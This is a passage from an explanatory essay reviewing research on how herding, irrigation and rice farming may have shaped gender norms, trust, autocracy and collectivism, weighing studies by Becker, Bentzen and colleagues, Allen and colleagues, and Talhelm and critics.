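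Becker's best evidence that men's absence matters comes from comparisons where the theory predicts no effect. Ploughing was also men's work, but ploughmen came home at night, and neither a ploughing ancestry nor an ancestry of keeping pigs or poultry consistently predicted any of these restrictions. Herding ancestry predicted infibulation but not male circumcision or milder forms of female genital cutting. A general tradition of male dominance would not easily explain these differences.

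Religion is harder to rule out as an alternative explanation. When Becker adjusted for religion, education, political hierarchy and several other factors, the estimate for restrictions on movement fell by almost two-thirds. The estimate for infidelity fell to about zero, entirely because of the adjustment for religion. As with the plough, herding may have had part of its effect through religion, or religion may have been a separate cause, and the adjustment cannot show which. Becker's results largely held up after adjusting for spatial correlation and shared language family, but those for infibulation were inconclusive because the women's ancestral languages belonged to only 11 families.

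Herding does not always lead to such restrictions. After the Black Death of 1348–1350, English landowners switched from crops to livestock and hired many women as servants. Becker knows of no evidence that English people adopted stricter rules about women's sexuality as a result. This fits the theory if the new work did not take husbands away from home. In that case, however, the share of income from livestock is only a rough guide to how often men were absent.

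### Family and strangers

Some herders move with their animals every season, a practice called transhumance. They have to trust relatives to look after valuable animals, and as they travel they meet strangers who may be rivals for water and grass. Le Rossignol and Lowes (2025), in *In-Group*, argue that these herders therefore learned to rely on their own group and be wary of everyone else.

Their measure is a person's average trust in family, neighbours and acquaintances minus their average trust in people met for the first time, foreigners and people of another religion, both on a scale from 0 to 3. The gap averages about 1.1 points. Among 61,719 people compared within their own countries, it was 0.23 to 0.33 points wider for those whose ancestors lived entirely from transhumance than for those whose ancestors did not practise it. Ancestry made no difference to whether people said that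 most people can be trusted, so herders' descendants do not seem to be less trusting in general.

The gap was also wider among children of immigrants from countries with more transhumance in their past, which suggests that families pass something on. In Kyrgyzstan, the gap was wider in households that still move to summer pastures than in other households that farm and keep animals. But this comparison can't show which came first, because families who trust their relatives more may find it easier to keep moving.

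The explanation has changed since an earlier version of the research. *Ancestral Livelihoods and Moral Universalism* (Le Rossignol and Lowes 2022) reported that the effect was especially strong where these herders dealt with people who made their living in other ways. The 2025 version reports that it is strongest where they met other herders, and describes farmers as trading partners whom the herders had little reason to distrust. The newer version uses maps of 2,013 migration routes and may well be right. But if the theory could explain both results, neither is strong evidence for it.

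### Grazing land as an instrument

Le Rossignol and Lowes also use land suited to grazing but not to crops as an instrument for herding, and get estimates of 0.31 to 0.62 points, with F-statistics between 6 and 10. Like Becker, they have to assume that such land affected morals only through herding. There are at least three reasons to doubt that assumption.

Poverty is another possible explanation for the link between herding and restrictions on women. Dry pasture supports fewer people than good farmland, and the people who live there now may be poorer and have less schooling. Becker found that historical population size and political hierarchy did not predict restrictions on women, which is somewhat reassuring. But the instrumental-variable estimates compare people only within countries and adjust for nothing else.

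Aridity could also matter directly, because scarce water can turn neighbours into rivals whether or not they keep herds. Le Rossignol and Lowes adjust for temperature and rainfall in their simple comparisons but not in their instrumental-variable estimates. They built the instrument largely from these two variables, so adjusting for them would remove much of the variation it relies on.

Weak states are the most serious alternative explanation for the findings on honour and trust. Governments have often had little control over dry, thinly populated land, and people without police or courts have good reason to rely on relatives and revenge. It is less obvious why a weak state would lead people to disapprove of abortion or restrict women's movement, so this objection is weaker against Becker's results.

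Cao and colleagues did not use Becker's instrument because it leaves out the Americas and, more fundamentally, because they object to how suitability is calculated. Researchers fit a statistical model to the places where herding peoples lived, identify the climates and soils typical of those places, and label similar land as suitable. If stronger farming peoples had pushed herders onto dry land, the model would rate dry land as good for herding partly because herders had been forced there. The instrument would then partly reflect the political history it is supposed to exclude. Le Rossignol and Lowes built their instrument in much the same way, so the objection applies to it too.

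Comparing neighbours avoids some of these problems. Grosjean cites the anthropologist Robert Edgerton's account of two East African tribes that lived in the same region but made their living differently, and one turned to violence more readily than the other. Tribes in the same region have roughly the same climate and are about equally far from any court, so neither factor is likely to explain the difference in violence. But with only two tribes, almost any other difference between them could explain it.

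## Irrigation and political hierarchy

Dry regions were home to herders, but also to some of the earliest powerful states, which grew up along desert rivers. In *Oriental Despotism* (1957), the historian Karl Wittfogel attributed absolute rule in ancient Egypt, Mesopotamia, India, China, the Andes and Mexico to large-scale irrigation.

### Wittfogel's argument

Where too little rain falls for crops, farmers depend on rivers. A family can dig a ditch, but damming a large river or clearing the silt from a long canal every year takes thousands of workers at once, so somebody has to conscript, feed and direct them. Somebody also has to decide whose field gets water first.

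In Wittfogel's account, irrigation work created a class of officials who could count people, keep records and give orders. They went on to raise armies, build palaces and collect taxes. No nobles, towns or churches were strong enough to oppose them, and their ruler became a despot. Finally, the state took control of religion. The ruler became a god, or the gods' chief representative, so that disobedience was a sin as well as a crime.

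Wittfogel did not apply this to all irrigation. In Japan, for example, the terrain kept irrigation works small and local, so farmers did not need a central authority to run them.

The most damaging objection is that, as archaeologists have found, states often existed centuries before large-scale irrigation. The anthropologist Edmund Leach argued in 1959 that one of the great canal systems of Sri Lanka grew piece by piece over more than a thousand years, without a bureaucracy to plan it. Causation may also run in reverse, because strong rulers may have been the ones able to build large canals. In Hunza, now in Pakistan, a ruler who came to power around 1790 ordered major irrigation works and united three small states. He then told villagers when to plant, water and harvest, and fined those who disobeyed. The canals evidently increased his power, but he was already powerful enough to have them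 built.

### Control of the water supply

Bentzen, Kaarsen and Wingender (2012), in *Irrigation and Autocracy*, argue that irrigation helped elites to gain power and keep it. They drop the claim that it created the state. An elite can control a canal by guarding the place where it leaves the river, but it can't control who gets rain. Canals are also expensive, so the rich tend to own them. A geographer they quote reports that wealthy families in early twentieth-century Persia bought desert, brought water to it and attracted tenants who were "easily reduced to virtual slavery".

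Irrigation also makes harvests more predictable. A landlord who knows how much water a plot received can estimate what it should have produced and punish a tenant who hands over too little. Egyptian officials similarly used the height of the Nile flood to set taxes in advance. Rulers who could collect taxes this easily had less reason to offer taxpayers a say in government.

Some local comparisons fit this account. A small elite owned most of the land in southern Mesopotamia, where farmers irrigated, while independent farmers were common in the rain-fed north. Across the districts of Punjab in the early 1920s, the share of land irrigated by canals had a 0.58 correlation with the share farmed by tenants. The final version of the study, *Irrigation and Autocracy* (2017), reports that land ownership also tends to be more unequal in countries that depend more on irrigation. The land records date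 from the early to mid-twentieth century, according to ScienceNordic's *Irrigation is the source of inequality*.

This version explains better than Wittfogel's why autocracy might persist after farming becomes less important, because landowners would fight to keep their privileges. But it explains less about worldviews, since landlords can hold power for centuries over tenants who detest them.

### Measuring the effect on democracy

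Good historical data on irrigation are scarce, and governments may have influenced how much of it there was. Bentzen and colleagues therefore measured how useful irrigation would be, using estimates from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. For each small square of the world map, the organization first checks whether soil, temperature and sunlight allow crops to grow, and whether there is enough rain or a water source nearby. It then estimates the yield with rain alone and the yield with as much water as the crops need. The researchers used the difference to calculate

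irrigation potential = farmland where irrigation would more than double yields / all potential farmland

If a country has 100,000 square kilometres of potential farmland and irrigation would more than double yields on 40,000 of them, it scores 0.4. Egypt and Turkmenistan score 1, Jordan 0.54, and Denmark and the United Kingdom 0.

The researchers chose doubling as the cut-off because it best predicted which societies in the Ethnographic Atlas irrigated. Even so, the correlation between irrigation potential and actual irrigation was only 0.31 among 312 societies with intensive farming, so potential accounts for about a tenth of the variation.

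*Irrigation And Autocracy* compares countries' irrigation potential with their scores on polity2, an index of democracy that runs from −10 to 10 and covers factors such as elections and limits on a leader's power. Across 160 countries, those with full irrigation potential scored 9.7 points lower between 1991 and 2010 than those with none. Among countries on the same continent, the gap was 5.8 points. The published abstract gives the gap as about six points.

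For example, Algeria scored 2 in 2010 and Turkey scored 7. Their irrigation potentials are 0.79 and 0.08, so a six-point effect would explain about 4.3 points of the five-point difference. But irrigation cannot explain why Turkey has since become much less democratic.

The gap was about 11 points among countries that Europeans never colonised and 3 to 6 points among former colonies, depending on the version of the study. Bentzen and colleagues suggest that colonial rule disrupted the older pattern.

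They also looked at pre-industrial societies in the Atlas, where modern oil wealth and colonial constitutions matter less. They measured whether a society had an elite that held its position by controlling scarce resources, especially land. In a later draft covering 770 farming societies, those on land with full irrigation potential were 17 percentage points more likely to have such an elite than those on land with none. The difference rose to about 32 points when they compared societies on the same continent and in the same language group, a comparison that partly addresses Galton's problem. But only 45 of the 826 societies with suitable records had an elite of this kind, and irrigation potential did not predict how communities chose their headmen.

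### Oil, Islam and conquest

Dry countries may be less democratic partly because of features they share other than a need for irrigation. Several have a lot of oil, which can pay for a government that does not depend on taxpayers. In the later draft, adjusting for oil production reduced the gap from 6.4 points to 5.1.

Adjusting for the share of Muslims in each country reduced the estimate from 5.8 to 3.7 points, which was significant only at the 10% level. As with the plough and herding, religion could be part of irrigation's effect or a separate cause. The economist Eric Chaney argued in 2012 for a separate cause, tracing the lack of democracy in the Arab world to the early Arab conquests. In Chaney's account, rulers in the conquered lands relied on slave armies and on alliances with religious leaders, which left other groups too weak to limit the rulers' power.

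The instrumental-variable results give another reason for doubt. In the later draft, the researchers used irrigation potential as an instrument for the share of each country's farmland that was irrigated in 1900. Among countries on the same continent, the estimate implied that irrigating all of a country's farmland would lower its score by 79 points. The most irrigated country in the data had irrigated 58% of its farmland, so its score would fall by 46 points on a scale that spans only 20.

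That is impossible, probably for two reasons. First, the instrument is weak, with an F-statistic of about 3, and fewer than 15% of the figures for 1900 come from actual records. Second, dryness may reduce democracy in ways unrelated to canals, which would violate the exclusion restriction. Bentzen and colleagues prefer to compare irrigation potential and democracy directly, which avoids the poor data but not the second problem.

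The countries with high irrigation potential also cluster, especially in a belt from North Africa to Central Asia. The estimate of 5.8 points has a t-statistic of about 3.7, too low to rule out the kind of coincidence that Conley and Kelly simulated. The country comparison is suggestive at best, but the evidence from pre-industrial societies is somewhat better.

### Canals without a central state

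Case studies of canal systems contradict Wittfogel more directly. In 1976 the anthropologists Robert and Eva Hunt reviewed research on canal irrigation, including their own fieldwork in southern Mexico. They found that local people often divided the water, maintained the canals and settled disputes themselves, even where a national government existed. In a later comparison, Robert Hunt found no clear relationship between the size of a canal system and whether a central authority ran it.

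Local control did not always mean equality, because the people who managed the water were often already powerful in their communities. The Hunts' work counts against Wittfogel's claim that large-scale irrigation requires a central bureaucracy, but it fits the theory that elites benefit from controlling water. Bentzen and colleagues argue that farmer-run systems tend to be short-lived because rulers and landlords have an incentive to seize them.

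The best-known counterexample is Bali, where the anthropologist Stephen Lansing studied rice farmers from the 1970s onwards. Water flows down the island's steep slopes through weirs and tunnels, from one farmers' association, or *subak*, to the next. The associations belong to networks of water temples and agree at temple meetings when each will plant.

Upstream farmers could simply take the water, but Lansing argues that they share it to control pests. If neighbouring fields all lie fallow at the same time, rats and insects run out of food. If the fields downstream are on a different schedule because they lack water, the pests survive there and spread uphill. But when everyone plants at once, everyone needs water at once, so the associations have to balance pest control against the demand for water.

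In 1993 Lansing and the ecologist James Kremer simulated 172 associations along two rivers. Harvests were best when groups of associations coordinated on roughly the scale of the real temple networks, and worse when every association acted alone or all followed one schedule. In the 1970s, the Indonesian government had encouraged farmers to plant new rice varieties as often as possible, regardless of the temple schedule, and pest outbreaks and water shortages followed.

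Bali shows that farmers can run a complicated irrigation system without a managing bureaucracy. Kings may still have played a part, since some historians argue that Balinese princes financed weirs and supported temples. Bali is also wet and steep, whereas Wittfogel wrote mainly about large rivers crossing dry plains.

### A river changes course

*The Economic Origins of Government* (Allen, Bertazzini and Heldring, 2022) studies a natural experiment in southern Iraq, the kind of place Wittfogel had in mind. Around 2850 BCE, floodwater broke through the banks of the rivers and took a new course. Farmers upstream of the break kept their water, but many downstream were left 30 to 40 kilometres from the nearest river, on land too dry to farm without river water.

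The researchers used this event to compare two theories. If elites set up governments to take other people's harvests, new states should have appeared where the river still watered the fields. If people set up governments to solve shared problems, states should have appeared where the river no longer did, because villages there needed to cooperate on long canals.

Allen and colleagues divided the region into 1,374 five-kilometre squares and used archaeological surveys to follow them through five periods from 3900 to 2700 BCE. Places that lost their river became 13 percentage points more likely to belong to a state and 12 points more likely to have a canal, compared with places whose water supply did not change. The increase in state membership came entirely from new states, such as Umma and Nippur. The city nearest to a place that lost its river was also 10 points more likely to have built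 a defensive wall and 22 points more likely to have left clay tablets, most of which record tribute.

Before the river moved, extended families called lineages settled disputes and organised work among their own members. The new rulers coordinated between lineages, whose heads still organised the labour. Their governments did not look much like Wittfogel's bureaucracies, and salaried officials came much later. The word *lugal*, literally "big man", had meant the head of a household or lineage and came to mean a king. It appears in the tablets only after the river moved.

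These results support Wittfogel's claim that a shortage of river water created a need for government, but they count against his next claim, that officials commanded a conscripted workforce.

This evidence does not settle whether people accepted these governments willingly. Unlike a farmer beside a river, a farmer who depends on a canal can lose the water supply for refusing to pay. Once canals had restored the harvest, they could therefore have made people easier to exploit. The effect on state formation was 18 points where many people already lived and only 2 points elsewhere. Allen and colleagues take this as a sign that cooperation was more valuable in crowded areas, but those areas also had more people to tax.

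The archaeological periods average about 240 years, which is too long to show whether the canals or the states came first. There are more than a thousand squares, but only seven states existed by the end, so the evidence rests on few independent cases. A cooperative government can also become oppressive. Historians cited in the study report that the assemblies that had shared in decisions lost influence from about 2000 BCE, while slavery became more important.

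### Grain that rulers can seize

A third theory explains why hierarchy also arose in places with plenty of rain. Mayshar, Moav and Pascali argue in *The Origin of the State* that hierarchy depends on appropriability, or how easily a ruler or landlord can find, measure and seize what others produce. Cereals ripen together, above ground, and people have to store them for months, so a tax collector knows when to come and what to take. Cassava is harder to seize because farmers can leave it in the ground until they need it, and it rots soon after they dig it up. In the University of Warwick's *Study sheds new light on the origin of civilisation* (2022), Mayshar calls productive root crops a "curse of plenty" because they prevented states from forming.

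The researchers tested this on 952 societies in the Ethnographic Atlas, which grades political hierarchy from 1, for no authority above the local community, to 5, for a large state. Societies that lived mainly on cereals scored 0.7 levels higher than others. Hierarchy might also have led societies to grow cereals, so the researchers used an instrument based on how many more calories the local land could produce from cereals than from roots and tubers. This raised the estimate to 1.2 levels, or 0.9 after adjusting for continent. Land that was more productive overall did not lead to more hierarchy once they took cereals into account.

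Cook, Duprey and colleagues (2023), in *The Origin of the State*, reproduced these figures but found that they depend on debatable choices. When they limited the influence of the most extreme 3% of values for the cereal advantage, the main estimate fell by half and was no longer significant. The original study had also counted societies without crops among those that did not grow cereals. When Cook and colleagues left these out, the effect of cereals was no longer significant in several versions of the analysis, but societies that relied more on farming of any kind had more hierarchy. This result is closer to the older view that farming in general led to states.

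In principle, appropriability explains more than waterworks do, because it covers rain-fed kingdoms and can treat irrigation as a special case in which rulers can predict the harvest especially easily. But the main tests compare cereals with productivity, not with canals. The theory also cannot explain why Egypt and Denmark, which both grew cereals, ended up with such different governments, so it does not replace the claim that irrigation made societies more autocratic.

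### Obedience and sacred kings

Bentzen and colleagues' later draft also examines opinions of democracy, using surveys from 1981 to 2009. About 96,000 people in 70 countries rated having a democratic political system from 1 (very bad) to 4 (very good). Within countries, people in districts with full irrigation potential gave ratings about 0.07 points lower than people in districts with none, or 0.06 points lower after adjusting for local geography. The difference was similar for a second question, which asked whether democracy is better than other systems despite its problems.

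The difference of 0.06 is only 2% of this scale's range, whereas six points is 30% of polity2's range. If irrigation made countries more autocratic, ordinary people's opinions of democracy can hardly be the main reason. After the adjustment for geography, the difference was significant only at the 10% level, and the researchers say they cannot tell whether attitudes affected local institutions or the other way round. The political scientists Amaney Jamal and Mark Tessler found that more than four in five people surveyed in several Arab countries in the 2000s considered democracy the best form of government.

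People who praise democracy may still value obedience. The same surveys include a question closer to Wittfogel's claim, about whether it would be good to have a strong leader who does not have to bother with parliament and elections, but the draft does not use it. Research linking irrigation to collectivism concerns loyalty to a group rather than submission to a ruler. A better test would be to compare views on strong leaders between children of immigrants whose ancestors irrigated and those whose ancestors relied on rain.

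The evidence of belief from the ancient world concerns religion, and it does not follow the pattern Wittfogel expected. Egyptians treated their king as a god, yet for most of their ancient history they relied on the Nile's annual flood to fill natural basins. The geographer Karl Butzer concluded in 1976 that local communities managed this without a central irrigation bureaucracy. Southern Mesopotamia depended more on long canals, but most of its kings claimed only to serve the gods. Only a few, such as Naram-Sin of Akkad in the twenty-third century BCE, declared themselves gods. If managing large waterworks made rulers divine, Mesopotamia should have had more divine kings than Egypt.

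Religion and water management overlapped in Mesopotamia. Early states governed from temples, among other buildings, and a temple helped to maintain at least one canal near the city of Lagash. Allen and colleagues note that two other titles for rulers, *en* and *ensi*, had stronger religious associations than *lugal*. *The Origins of Political Institutions* links changes in the balance of power between king and priests to the weather, and suggests that a milder climate between 2550 and 2350 BCE reduced the palace's need to share power with the temple.

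Kings wanted credit for the water. Hammurabi of Babylon gave one canal a name meaning "Hammurabi is the abundance of the people". The name shows what he wanted his subjects to think, but the farmers who used the canal left almost no record of whether they agreed. In Bali, farmers make offerings to a goddess of the crater lake, whom they regard as the source of their water, and her priests help settle disputes between irrigation associations. Their belief that the water was sacred supported a system in which farmers made most decisions together.

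The worship of kings also did not last as long as the technology that was supposed to sustain it. Egyptians continued to water their fields from the Nile long after converting to Christianity and then to Islam, both of which forbid the worship of kings.

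## Rice, wheat and obligations to others

Bali's rice farmers ran their canals by agreement among neighbours. The psychologist Thomas Talhelm argues, in what he calls the rice theory, that many generations of this kind of cooperation made people in rice-growing regions more collectivist, meaning that they give more weight to their duties to family, friends and neighbours and less to their own independence. He argues that wheat regions became more individualist because wheat farmers needed their neighbours less.

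### Shared water and borrowed labour

Talhelm and Oishi, in *How Rice Farming Shaped Culture in Southern China*, explain why growing rice might make neighbours depend on one another. Paddy rice grows in standing water, in plots that farmers fill and drain. It yields about 5 tonnes per hectare with irrigation and 1.2 tonnes on dry land, so farmers have good reason to build canals. Farmers who share a canal often have to agree when to flood their fields and how to divide the water in a dry year. They also have to clear silt from the channels, a job that benefits everyone but is too big for one family. Near Shanghai, some fields lay below the water level, and a family with a sound wall could still lose its crop if a neighbour's wall collapsed.

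Rice also takes more work. A survey of Chinese farms in the 1930s found that farmers spent 50 days per acre on each rice crop and 25 on wheat. Families worked in one another's fields during the busiest weeks, when they transplanted seedlings and harvested, and kept strict accounts of the labour they owed. In a village in Yunnan, the anthropologist Fei Xiaotong found that a household that couldn't return the labour it had received had to hire workers to go in its place. Farmers in the Congo also helped one another to clear land, but there the host repaid everyone the same day in banana beer.

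Most wheat farmers relied on rain, so they did not need their neighbours' cooperation to water their fields. They helped one another too, but a quarrel was less risky for them than for rice farmers. In Japan, rice villages punished uncooperative families by cutting them off from most of village life, and a family without help might not get its rice planted in time.

The theory predicts that rice farmers have strong duties towards the people they depend on, not that they are kinder in general. Such duties are compatible with wariness of everyone else.

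Rice farming does not always lead to cooperation. In coastal Georgia and South Carolina, landowners forced enslaved people to grow rice. Much of the rice in South-East Asia depends on rain rather than irrigation, while Indian farmers irrigate a lot of their wheat. The share of farmland under rice is therefore only a rough measure of how much neighbours had to cooperate.

### Students from rice and wheat provinces

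Talhelm, Zhang and colleagues (2014) tested the theory in *Large-scale psychological differences within China explained by rice versus wheat agriculture* by comparing 1,162 Han Chinese participants, mostly students who had never farmed for a living. People north of the Yangtze traditionally grew wheat and millet, while people around the river and to the south grew rice, but both groups share a country and an ethnicity.

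The students did up to three tasks. In one, they chose which of two things went with a third, such as whether a dog or a carrot went with a rabbit. Psychologists call choosing the carrot holistic, because rabbits eat carrots, and choosing the dog analytic, because dogs and rabbits are both animals. In another task, students drew circles for themselves and their friends, and the researchers measured how much larger they drew themselves. In the last, they imagined a business deal with a friend or a stranger who turned out to be honest or dishonest, and could then pay to reward or punish that person.

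Students from provinces with more rice paddies chose more holistic pairings (such as a rabbit with a carrot), drew themselves about the same size as their friends, and favoured friends over strangers more strongly in a business task. The business task comes closest to measuring a moral belief because it shows whom people think they owe special treatment, whereas the pairings don't show any view about obligations. However, only 166 students did the business task.

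Northern and southern China differ in much more than crops, so the researchers also compared neighbouring counties along the border between the rice and wheat regions. Scientific American's *Does Rice Farming Lead to Collectivist Thinking?* reports that this comparison involved 224 people. Rice takes up 2% of farmland in Bozhou, for example, and 67% in nearby Huainan. The differences were about as large along the border as across the whole country.

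### The critics and a partial reply

Ruan, Xie and Zhang (2014), in *Does Rice Farming Shape Individualism and Innovation?*, re-analysed the data and found most of the results fragile. Some provinces had far more students than others. Fujian supplied 142 of the 515 people who drew circles and Shanghai only two, while three provinces had one student each in the business task. The critics excluded provinces with more than 100 students in the first two tasks and provinces with fewer than five in the business task. They then added adjustments for income and past rates of disease, two rival explanations of collectivism. The table shows the estimated difference between a province with only rice paddies and one with none.

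| Task | Original | Without over- or under-sampled provinces | Also adjusting for income and disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holistic pairings | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.36 (not significant) |
| Size of own circle | −0.20 | −0.17 (10% level only) | −0.12 (not significant) |
| Favouring friends | 2.57 | 1.73 (not significant) | 0.13 (not significant) |

The last column leaves out several provinces that had no disease figures, so it weakens the original results less than it appears to. The estimates for the first two tasks shrank by about a third and 40% respectively, and the smaller samples made them less precise. The estimate for favouring friends is close to zero, but its margin of error is wide enough to include the original figure.

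Talhelm and colleagues had reported fewer divorces and fewer invention patents in rice provinces, using figures from the mid-1990s. The critics found that by 2009 neither link was significant, and that rice provinces had more patents of all kinds per person. However, Zhu, in *The agricultural root of innovation in China*, found evidence on innovation that supports the rice theory. Patents also depend on universities, industries and government policy, so they are a poor measure of collectivism for either side.

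In a separate survey of 1,663 people in 15 provinces, rice-growing Guangdong scored as the least collectivist and Heilongjiang, in the north, as the most. Talhelm and Oishi reply that such surveys measure whether people agree with vague, warm statements, such as that what is good for their organisation is good for them. China also scores as less collectivist than the United States on surveys of this kind.

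That is a reasonable objection to the survey, but a theory becomes hard to refute if its supporters can set aside any measure whose results contradict it. The critics also found, using census data rather than self-reports, that three-generation households are no more common in rice provinces, and the objection does not answer this finding.

Roberts (2015), in *Large-scale psychological differences within China explained by rice vs. wheat agriculture*, adds that the study did not directly control for historical relations between groups. This is Galton's problem again, because neighbouring rice provinces may share a culture for reasons unrelated to rice.

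### Stricter norms in rice regions

Shared canals might also lead people to insist that everyone follow the same rules. Psychologists call norms tight when people largely agree on how to behave and tolerate little deviation. *Historically rice-farming societies have tighter social norms in China and worldwide* (Talhelm and English, 2020) used an existing survey that asked 11,662 people in 31 Chinese provinces about the tightness of norms.

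Provinces with more rice paddies had tighter norms. The correlation was 0.20, or 0.33 after adjusting for income and urbanisation. It was 0.43 among ten provinces along the rice-wheat border, such as Jiangsu, where rice takes up 60% of farmland, and Shandong, where the figure is 2%. Norms were also tighter where the land suited rice, regardless of what people grew there. This makes it less likely that strict norms led people to grow rice, because norms don't affect the climate. Across 32 countries, the correlation between rice and tight norms was 0.51.

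These results make the theory more plausible, but they come from few independent cases. Income was more strongly linked to tight norms than rice was, and it is so closely correlated with urbanisation in China (0.89) that it is hard to adjust for both. Rice provinces are also next to one another, so the spatial correlation that weakened the plough finding is a problem here too.

### Two state farms in Ningxia

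The best evidence for the rice theory comes from two state farms in northern Ningxia, a dry part of northern China. The government founded Lianhu in 1955 and Qukou, 56 kilometres away, in 1956. Farmers at Lianhu grow rice. Most of Qukou lies 50 to 100 metres above the Yellow River on sandy soil, where flooding fields is impractical, so farmers there grow wheat and other dryland crops. In 2017, Talhelm and Dong tested 234 farmers from the two farms (*People quasi-randomly assigned to farm rice are more collectivistic*, 2024).

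The workers did not choose their crop. The government sent ordinary citizens, army veterans and, during the Cultural Revolution, educated young people from the cities. Officials do not seem to have matched people to crops either. Farm records show that when a programme brought young people from Zhejiang, a rice province, around 1960, almost equal numbers went to the rice farm and the wheat farm. Only one of the 234 farmers was born in a province that grew mostly rice, and 98% of their parents came from wheat provinces.

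Talhelm and Dong also checked whether the farms were alike in other ways. Average temperatures differ by less than one degree in both July and January. Lianhu gets 181 millimetres of rain a year and covers 990 hectares, while Qukou gets 171 millimetres and covers 1,180 hectares. Neither farm took over established farming villages with their own customs, since Lianhu had been an uninhabited wetland and Qukou mostly unfarmed desert soil. The same state organisation ran both farms, and both started letting families keep their own profits within months of each other.

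The farmers did versions of the three tasks from the student study. Some struggled to think of friends to draw, so the researchers added a version with family members. In the business task, farmers could imagine spending up to 100 yuan to add up to 1,000 yuan to the other person's bank account or remove it. The score was

(reward to friend − punishment of friend) − (reward to stranger − punishment of stranger)

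Suppose a farmer would spend 60 yuan to reward an honest friend and 20 to punish a dishonest one, but 40 to reward an honest stranger and 50 to punish a dishonest one. The farmer's score is (60 − 20) − (40 − 50) = 50. A score above zero means the farmer treats friends better than strangers for the same behaviour.

| Measure | Result at the rice farm | Correlation | p-value | Size of the difference |
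|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own circle compared with family | Smaller | 0.18 | 0.010 | About two-thirds of the gap between the UK and Japan |
| Own circle compared with friends | No reliable difference | 0.07 | 0.377 | – |
| Favouring friends | Stronger | 0.18 | 0.009 | About half the gap between the US and Singapore |
| Holistic pairings | More | 0.15 | 0.025 | 28% of the gap between northern and southern China |

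A correlation of 0.18 means that the farm a person lived on accounts for only about 3% of the variation between individuals, so many wheat farmers were more collectivist than many rice farmers. The differences between the farms look larger when compared with differences between countries, because people within a country also vary a lot.

The result for favouring friends is the most relevant to moral beliefs, and it fits the theory closely. Rice and wheat farmers differed most in how they treated strangers, with rice farmers punishing a dishonest stranger more harshly. The result for holistic pairings is the weakest. It appeared only after the researchers adjusted for differences between the two groups, especially in age and mothers' education, and the p-value without adjustment was 0.52. The researchers had not registered their analysis plan in advance, which left them more freedom to choose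 between versions of the analysis.

Because of water shortages, Lianhu has made about a third of its farmers grow dryland crops each year since 2000, in rotation. Farmers who had not grown rice that year gave much the same answers as those who had. Talhelm and Dong conclude that people follow the norms of their community whether or not they have grown rice recently. This is plausible, but any other lasting difference between the two farms would produce the same result.

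### What two farms can establish

The Ningxia comparison avoids most of the problems with studies based on maps. The government decided who would grow rice, so people cannot have chosen it because they wanted to work closely with others. The rice and wheat farmers live in the same climate under the same laws. Nearly all their families came from wheat provinces, so inherited rice customs and genetic differences are unlikely explanations for differences between the two groups.

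The main weakness is that there are only two farms, and only one grew rice, though many people went to each. If Lianhu had an unusually strict director in its early years, or Qukou had a bitter feud, that could have affected hundreds of people. The statistical tests treat each farmer as a separate case, so they are good evidence that the farms differ but much weaker evidence that rice is the reason. Testing a second pair of farms would be more useful than testing another thousand farmers from these two.

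There are smaller doubts too. Farmers volunteered after hearing about the study from their work-division leaders, so they may not be typical. The records show who came to the farms but not whether people who disliked close cooperation later left Lianhu. Qukou's 171 millimetres of rain is very little for wheat, so its farmers presumably did some irrigation too. That would make the contrast between the farms smaller than the theory assumes, and leave it unclear whether shared water or shared labour caused the difference.

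Talhelm and Oishi describe an experiment in Sri Lanka that directly tested the effects of sharing water. The government assigned farmers to new irrigation networks by lottery, and the economists Keitaro Aoyagi, Yasuyuki Sawada and Masahiro Shoji studied the results. The longer farmers shared a network, the more they trusted others in it. Their trust in people from other networks, or in people generally, did not rise as much. This is good evidence that sharing water creates local ties, but it does not show that the ties would last if the farmers stopped sharing it, because people who still share water have practical reasons to trust each other.

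The Ningxia farms were about 60 years old when the researchers tested the farmers, 73.5% of whom had grown up there. If rice caused the difference, it did so within two or three generations. The difference in holistic thinking was much smaller than that between northern and southern China, where rice villages also have family clans and other institutions that may strengthen collectivism. People at Lianhu still grow rice, so the comparison shows how quickly a difference can form but can't show how long it lasts once people stop farming.

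The students in the 2014 study had never farmed for a living, which suggests that the differences can outlast farm work. But later research described by Chicago Booth, on students who moved between regions, found that their thinking also depends on where they live now. Students' thinking generally became less holistic over time, but it changed less among those who moved from wheat to rice regions. Moving to a big city made no measurable difference.

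### Irrigation of any crop

If sharing water makes people collectivist, other irrigated crops should have the same effect as rice. The economist Johannes Buggle tested this worldwide in *Irrigation, Collectivism and Long-Run Technological Divergence* and found that people whose ancestors irrigated their crops have stronger collectivist norms today.

In the final version, published in 2020, Buggle used the Ethnographic Atlas to estimate what share of each country's people descend from irrigators. The main measure of collectivism came from surveys that the psychologist Geert Hofstede began among IBM employees in the late 1960s. Countries with a larger share of irrigators' descendants were more collectivist, and Buggle found the same pattern among districts within countries and among immigrants and their children in Europe. The results held when Buggle used the suitability of ancestral land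 for irrigation as an instrumental variable.

Australia shows why ancestry matters in this analysis. Irrigation would greatly benefit about two-thirds of its soil, but most Australians descend from people who relied on rain to farm in Britain. Australia is one of the most individualist countries. If local land mattered more than ancestry, Australians should be much more collectivist.

Like other geographic comparisons, these are weakened because most of the variation in ancestral irrigation is between large regions of the world, which also differ in other ways. They also cannot easily show whether people learned to conform from their neighbours or their rulers. If canals strengthened despots and despots demanded conformity, descendants of irrigators would be collectivist even if their ancestors had never cooperated willingly. The Ningxia comparison helps separate these explanations, because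 farmers on the two farms differed despite having the same rulers.

### Duties to neighbours and obedience to rulers

Irrigation could encourage both cooperation and autocracy, because a village can divide its water by agreement and still hand over much of its harvest to whoever controls the canal. The outcome probably depends on who can cut off the supply, and one long canal is much easier to cut off than hundreds of small streams.

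Some of Buggle's results fit this explanation. Descendants of societies that had both centralised states and land suited to irrigation were more likely to value obedience and to favour strong political leaders. Near large rivers, but not small ones, land suited to irrigation was also linked to acceptance of authority. This evidence also comes from maps, so it is suggestive at best.

Some landlords in Iran used water to dominate their tenants, but the country also has examples of cooperation. Iranians built qanats, underground channels that carry groundwater to fields and villages. Naghavi and Shaeyan (2023), in *Qanats*, argue that digging and maintaining these small systems required cooperative local institutions, and that these institutions produced a local culture of cooperation.

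Strong local loyalties may help autocrats. Buggle found that, compared with other people, descendants of irrigators trust their own group more and people in general less. Villagers who are loyal to one another but wary of the next village would find it hard to unite against a ruler. Nobody has directly tested whether this helps autocrats, but cooperation between neighbours does not require political freedom. The rice farmers at Lianhu developed their stronger loyalty to friends on a farm that an authoritarian state had founded, staffed and run.

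## Farming and the gods

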